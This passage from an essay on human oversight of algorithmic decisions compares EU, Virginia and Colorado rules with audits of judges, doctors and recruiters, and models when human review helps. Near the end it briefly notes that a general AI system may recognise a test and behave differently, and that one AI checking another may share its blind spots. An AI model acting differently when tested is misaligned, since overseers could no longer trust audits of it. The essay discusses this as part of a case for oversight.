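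The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it in any particular case, and halt the system, for instance with a stop button. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

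Apart from that rule about matches, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to catch errors but sets no rate at which they must do so, although a court might one day read more into the word "effectively". The only psychological problem it names is over-reliance. A warning about over-reliance would not have helped the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested. They gave the AI too little weight, and it still reduced their accuracy in some cases because they counted the same evidence twice.

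Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law postponed it shortly before its original start date of 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It will apply to uses such as hiring and courts from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Companies therefore still have no official standard for what effective oversight involves.

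Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, present their side, and contest the decision. This protects people only if the human who intervenes is able and willing to look at the case afresh.

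Much depends on the word "solely", since an employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off on every rejection. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission has since proposed to weaken Article 22, but the digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states dropped the change from a draft. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun, so the existing text still stands.

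Virginia has a much shorter rule for its criminal courts. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a judicial officer to make every decision about release before trial, and bars any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. The definition of a tool is broad enough to cover a simple points formula. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that the bill aimed to prevent over-reliance on AI and keep human judgment central. But the rule doesn't specify how carefully the judge must look, so a judge who approved every recommendation within seconds would arguably comply.

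Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers employers, lenders, insurers and others whose algorithms materially influence important decisions. It lets a rejected applicant request "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable", but it does not require a person to approve each decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to reverse the decision, and know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. They must also consider the relevant evidence and not "default to the system output".

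That last condition is close to what experimenters measure, but an employer would find it hard to prove. A reviewer who reads each file and agrees with a correct algorithm reverses no more decisions than one who never opens the file. An employer could tell them apart by occasionally giving reviewers cases in which the algorithm's answer is known to be wrong.

Colorado's duties start on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The detailed regulations were still in draft in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months after the final version and named human review as one of the highest-impact obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In June, the legal news site LawFuel reported that a court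 had paused enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law, so employers may have the duty for some time before the state can enforce it.

### Four jobs for the reviewer

Together, these rules give the human reviewer the jobs of correcting errors in single cases, adding information the system lacks, answering for decisions and hearing appeals, and stopping a system that is failing across many cases. Someone who is bad at one of these jobs may be good at another.

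Most of the audits test whether people correct errors in individual cases. Bail judges do poorly on average, but results vary with the setting. The results from the child maltreatment hotline are encouraging, because staff departed from the score more often when its estimate of the risk was wrong.

The audits also test, less directly, whether people add useful information. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. If reviewers mostly acted on facts of this kind, their overrides would beat the model. The doctors in the heart attack audit had such information from the electrocardiogram, and it justified many decisions that had looked like mistakes.

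A person can supply information without having the final say. A hospital can add the electrocardiogram to the model's inputs. A court can have the judge record that a defendant threatened a witness, then add a fixed number of points to the defendant's score. The final say matters when a fact is so unusual that nobody planned for it. But a person who may overrule a formula because of such a fact may also overrule it for much weaker reasons. The hiring specialists who replaced their own formula's ratings had no extra facts about the candidates.

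The case for having someone answer for decisions mostly doesn't depend on accuracy. If a court jails someone, he can ask a particular judge for her reasons and appeal against them, and an audit that counts missed court dates doesn't measure this benefit. The available evidence is about how blame affects judges. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can shield a judge from blame, and judges facing re-election more often followed recommendations to jail, with no clear effect on misconduct. Making someone answerable may therefore change decisions without improving them.

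Appeals also reveal only some of a system's errors, which affects Colorado's approach. A rejected applicant may ask for a review, but someone who gets an interview by mistake won't. The only errors reviewers see are wrongful rejections that someone contests, so an employer can't use appeals to estimate how often its system is wrong.

Audits of individual decisions do not test whether people can stop a failing system. In experiments, few physicians noticed without prompting that an AI had become unreliable. Part of the difficulty is that one reviewer sees few cases. If an AI's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, a reviewer who sees 20 cases a day will see an average of two errors a day instead of one, and can easily put the difference down to chance. An office that tracks 2,000 cases a day will see about 100 extra errors a day, if it learns the outcomes. Doctors had used the biased health score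 one patient at a time, but researchers found the bias by comparing scores with illness across nearly 50,000 patients.

### Automating where people predictably do worse

The argument for automation starts with the people harmed by human errors. A defendant who spends two months in jail because a judge misread his risk gains nothing from the judge being human, and neither does the victim of someone the judge should have detained. If an audit can show in advance where such errors will happen, a court that keeps the judge's discretion in those cases is choosing to let them continue. Rambachan's simulation of partly replacing New York judges best supports this argument because it automated decisions only where the evidence of mistakes was clearest.

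One argument for leaving the final say with judges is that they may have legitimate aims that the model leaves out, though this matters less in bail than in sentencing. Another is that most of the predicted gains come from simulations, and nobody has yet shown in a field trial that a court achieves them by automating these decisions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who are sympathetic to algorithms, give the reply that should worry a court most. They found many of the algorithms that American courts and police adopted disappointing. Some were no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and others discriminated. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame "shoddy construction". Before an algorithm can be trained, someone has to choose the data, the outcome to predict and how much weight to give each kind of error. A single bad choice, such as predicting the cost of care instead of illness, can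 ruin the algorithm. Current regulation gives builders and buyers little reason to be careful.

A court should therefore compare its judges with the product it would buy, not with the best model an economist can build. Dane County's score did well enough to become one of the country's best-known tools, yet following it in every case would have led to more needless cash bail.

Ludwig and Mullainathan still conclude that it is easier to improve a fragile algorithm than a fallible person. They have some stake in this, since they acknowledge funding for the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build a new risk tool for New York. The health score supports their conclusion, but only because researchers had unusual access to it. Their argument is a good reason to automate if the algorithm is independently tested, but a poor one if nobody outside the company can examine it.

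### A person to appeal to

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue that people are always needed for recourse, a way to correct wrong decisions. Manchanda and colleagues repeat the argument in the Houston study, which Garrett and Rudin co-wrote. The algorithm may be wrong, or the case may involve circumstances that no rule covers. The record may also contain a mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. Manchanda and colleagues add that such mistakes should be rare but are pervasive in criminal justice data.

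This argument doesn't depend on judges predicting well. A judge who ranks a thousand defendants less accurately than the algorithm could still notice that a warrant has the wrong name on it.

A human's final say depends on being able to see what the algorithm did, which is why Garrett and Rudin oppose complicated or secret models in criminal justice. A defendant who knows that each prior arrest adds a point can show that he has two arrests, not three, and work out how much the correction changes his score. With a model of many hundreds of trees, he may not be able to tell whether the mistake mattered. Garrett and Rudin also say that such models have not been shown to do better than simple ones. In bail, the advantage of a complex model seems small, judging by the more sophisticated algorithm that Angelova and colleagues tried.

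One objection is that recourse requires a person who can reverse a decision, not one who approves every decision. A court could automate routine rulings and give each defendant a quick hearing on request. How well this replaces prior approval depends on how much harm occurs before the hearing. A rejected job applicant can usually wait a week for a review, but a jailed defendant may lose his job in that time, and a defendant with no lawyer, or a very busy one, may never ask for a hearing. The case for involving a person in the first decision is strong when that decision can do damage that a later one can't undo.

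Some people would want a human judge even if she made more mistakes than an algorithm, because they think a defendant is owed a hearing from someone who can understand him. No audit can refute this view. But discretion has its own legitimacy problem, since release rates in New York differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan quote a judge who found it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that punishment should depend on who happens to hear the case. This is an old dispute in law between fixed rules, which are predictable, and flexible standards, which leave room for circumstances, and it remains when the rule comes from a computer.

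### Oversight by institutions

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers are wrong to rely on human oversight as a safeguard for government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt, and by letting the agency and the vendor blame an algorithm's errors on the official who was supposed to catch them.

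Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works in practice. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For bail, a county might have to run a trial like the one in Dane County before it relies on its judges to catch a score's mistakes.

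*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14 and claims there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong, given the evidence from the hotline staff. Green's narrower demand for evidence about the particular arrangement an agency wants to use fits the research better, because results differ so much between settings.

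Institutional oversight is well suited to stopping a failing system because an agency can collect outcomes across thousands of cases. It does much less for a defendant whose file contains somebody else's conviction and who needs the error corrected immediately. It could also protect bad human decisions. If a court must prove that an algorithm is good enough before using it, but never has to prove the same about its judges, it may keep relying on the judges even when the algorithm is more accurate. An agency could avoid this by auditing its current decisions to the same standard.

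### Discretion for people who have shown skill

The data weigh against letting only the judges who beat the algorithm overrule it. About 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to beat it, and a court might hope that restricting overrides to those judges would keep the useful overrides and remove many of the harmful ones.

In that city, a judge heard about 610 cases on average in three and a half years. At the average rates, she would have released about 50 people whom the algorithm would have jailed. If 30% of them committed misconduct, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, far too wide to tell whether her decisions reflected skill or luck. Narrowing it to 3 points would take about 900 such overrides, or roughly sixty years of cases. Because of the selective labels problem, her decisions to jail people whom the algorithm would have released can't be graded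 without further assumptions.

Skill is easier to establish where an employer can test it. A hospital can give radiologists a few hundred old X-rays for which it has reliable diagnoses, then use the results to decide who may overrule the AI on which conditions. The test covers only what is in the X-ray and the file, so it can miss a doctor who is good at talking to patients. Judges hold their power by election or appointment, so a court administrator would need a law that permits taking it away on the basis of a statistical score.

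### Sending only some cases to a person

A court or hospital can have a person review some cases and let the AI decide the rest. The invented figures below are for an AI that decides 1,000 cases. It marks 900 as clear and 100 as doubtful, and it is much more accurate in the clear ones. The human reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 10% of its correct answers.

| | Clear cases (900) | Doubtful cases (100) | Total errors |
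|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Person reviews everything | 99 | 22 | 121 |
| Person reviews only doubtful cases | 30 | 22 | 52 |

In the doubtful cases, the reviewer corrects 24 of 40 errors and makes 6 of 60 correct answers wrong, so her review improves accuracy. In the clear cases, she corrects 18 errors but makes 87 correct answers wrong. Reviewing every case is therefore the worst of the three policies.

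Whether a case should go to a person depends on *p*, the chance that the AI is wrong about it. As before, let *c* be the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of correct answers she spoils. Let *H* be the harm from an error by the AI and *K* the harm from a correct answer that she spoils. Review is worthwhile when

*p* · *c* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *s* · *K*

If both harms are equal, the reviewer in the example should review cases where the AI has more than a 14% chance of being wrong. The AI is wrong in 40% of the doubtful cases and about 3% of the clear ones, so reviewing only the doubtful cases is better than reviewing all or none. If she made only 1% of correct answers wrong, the threshold would fall to 1.6%, and she should review everything. If the threshold stayed at 14% but the AI were wrong in only 10% of the doubtful cases, she should review nothing.

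The harm an error causes matters as much as the accuracy. Suppose every AI error is a missed cancer, every correct answer the reviewer overturns is a needless call-back for a healthy woman, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless call-back. The limit then also falls to 1.6%, and universal review is the better choice even though it produces more errors. This is one reason a screening programme might reasonably want a radiologist to read every mammogram while a different service automates most of its decisions.

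The rule works only if the AI's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. If the hospital picked 100 cases at random for review, total errors would rise from 70 to about 75, which is worse than having no review. The reviewer also never sees the 30 errors in the clear cases, so she wouldn't notice if their number grew. To guard against this, the hospital could have her check 90 random clear cases and record her opinion without changing the outcome. She would normally disagree with the AI in about 10 of them, but that would rise to about 18 if the AI's error rate in clear cases went from 1 in 30 to 1 in 5. The rise would be a useful warning even if her opinions weren't very accurate.

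Alur and colleagues simulated a cautious rule for bleeding patients that automated few decisions and changed none. Rambachan's results suggest that a rule of this kind would suit bail, with judges deciding cases in the middle risk bands. Virginia's law would not allow this, because a judicial officer must decide every case. Colorado's approach to hiring would allow such a rule, as long as rejected applicants could ask for a review.

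### From risk scores to general AI systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from narrow systems that make one kind of prediction over and over. The New York audit used hundreds of thousands of similar decisions. A general AI system might draft a contract and then change a company's database, so there may be too few similar cases to estimate how often it is wrong, or how often a reviewer would notice.

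A bail score can err only by giving the wrong number from a known set, but an AI agent that runs code and sends messages can also make mistakes that nobody has listed, so there is no measured value of *p* or *c* for them. The agent's stated confidence may be least reliable in those cases. A general system may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would make even a careful audit misleading.

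Many organisations use the same few general models, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, all five reject one in ten. Correlated errors also undermine the popular idea of having one AI check another, because the checker may catch most familiar errors but miss almost all of those that come from a blind spot both models share.

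In much of the work people now give to AI, errors are also hard to define. In Anthropic's trial with policy analysts, for example, no outcome could show who had chosen badly. A person who approves only the finished report on such work may formally have the final say but very little influence over the result.

These differences weaken the case for relying on a person to approve each action by a general AI system. If judges struggle to improve on a formula with nine inputs and a clear outcome, there is little reason to expect a reviewer to do well with hundreds of pages of an agent's work. But the same differences strengthen the case for having people decide what such a system may do, especially where its actions can't be undone, and for keeping the ability to shut it down, because a failure that is new, shared and hard to measure could spread widely before anyone corrected it. This argument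 rests on how the systems differ, and no audit of judges, doctors or recruiters has tested it.

AI companies disagree publicly about how much control humans should keep. In November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both supported keeping humans in charge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

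A bail decision involves both a task and an act of governing, which Amodei distinguishes. Estimating whether a defendant will miss court is a task, and the audits give good evidence that an algorithm can often do it better than a judge. Deciding how many people to jail to prevent one more missed hearing is part of governing. That choice sets the level of predicted risk above which defendants are jailed, and more accurate predictions don't show what that level should be.
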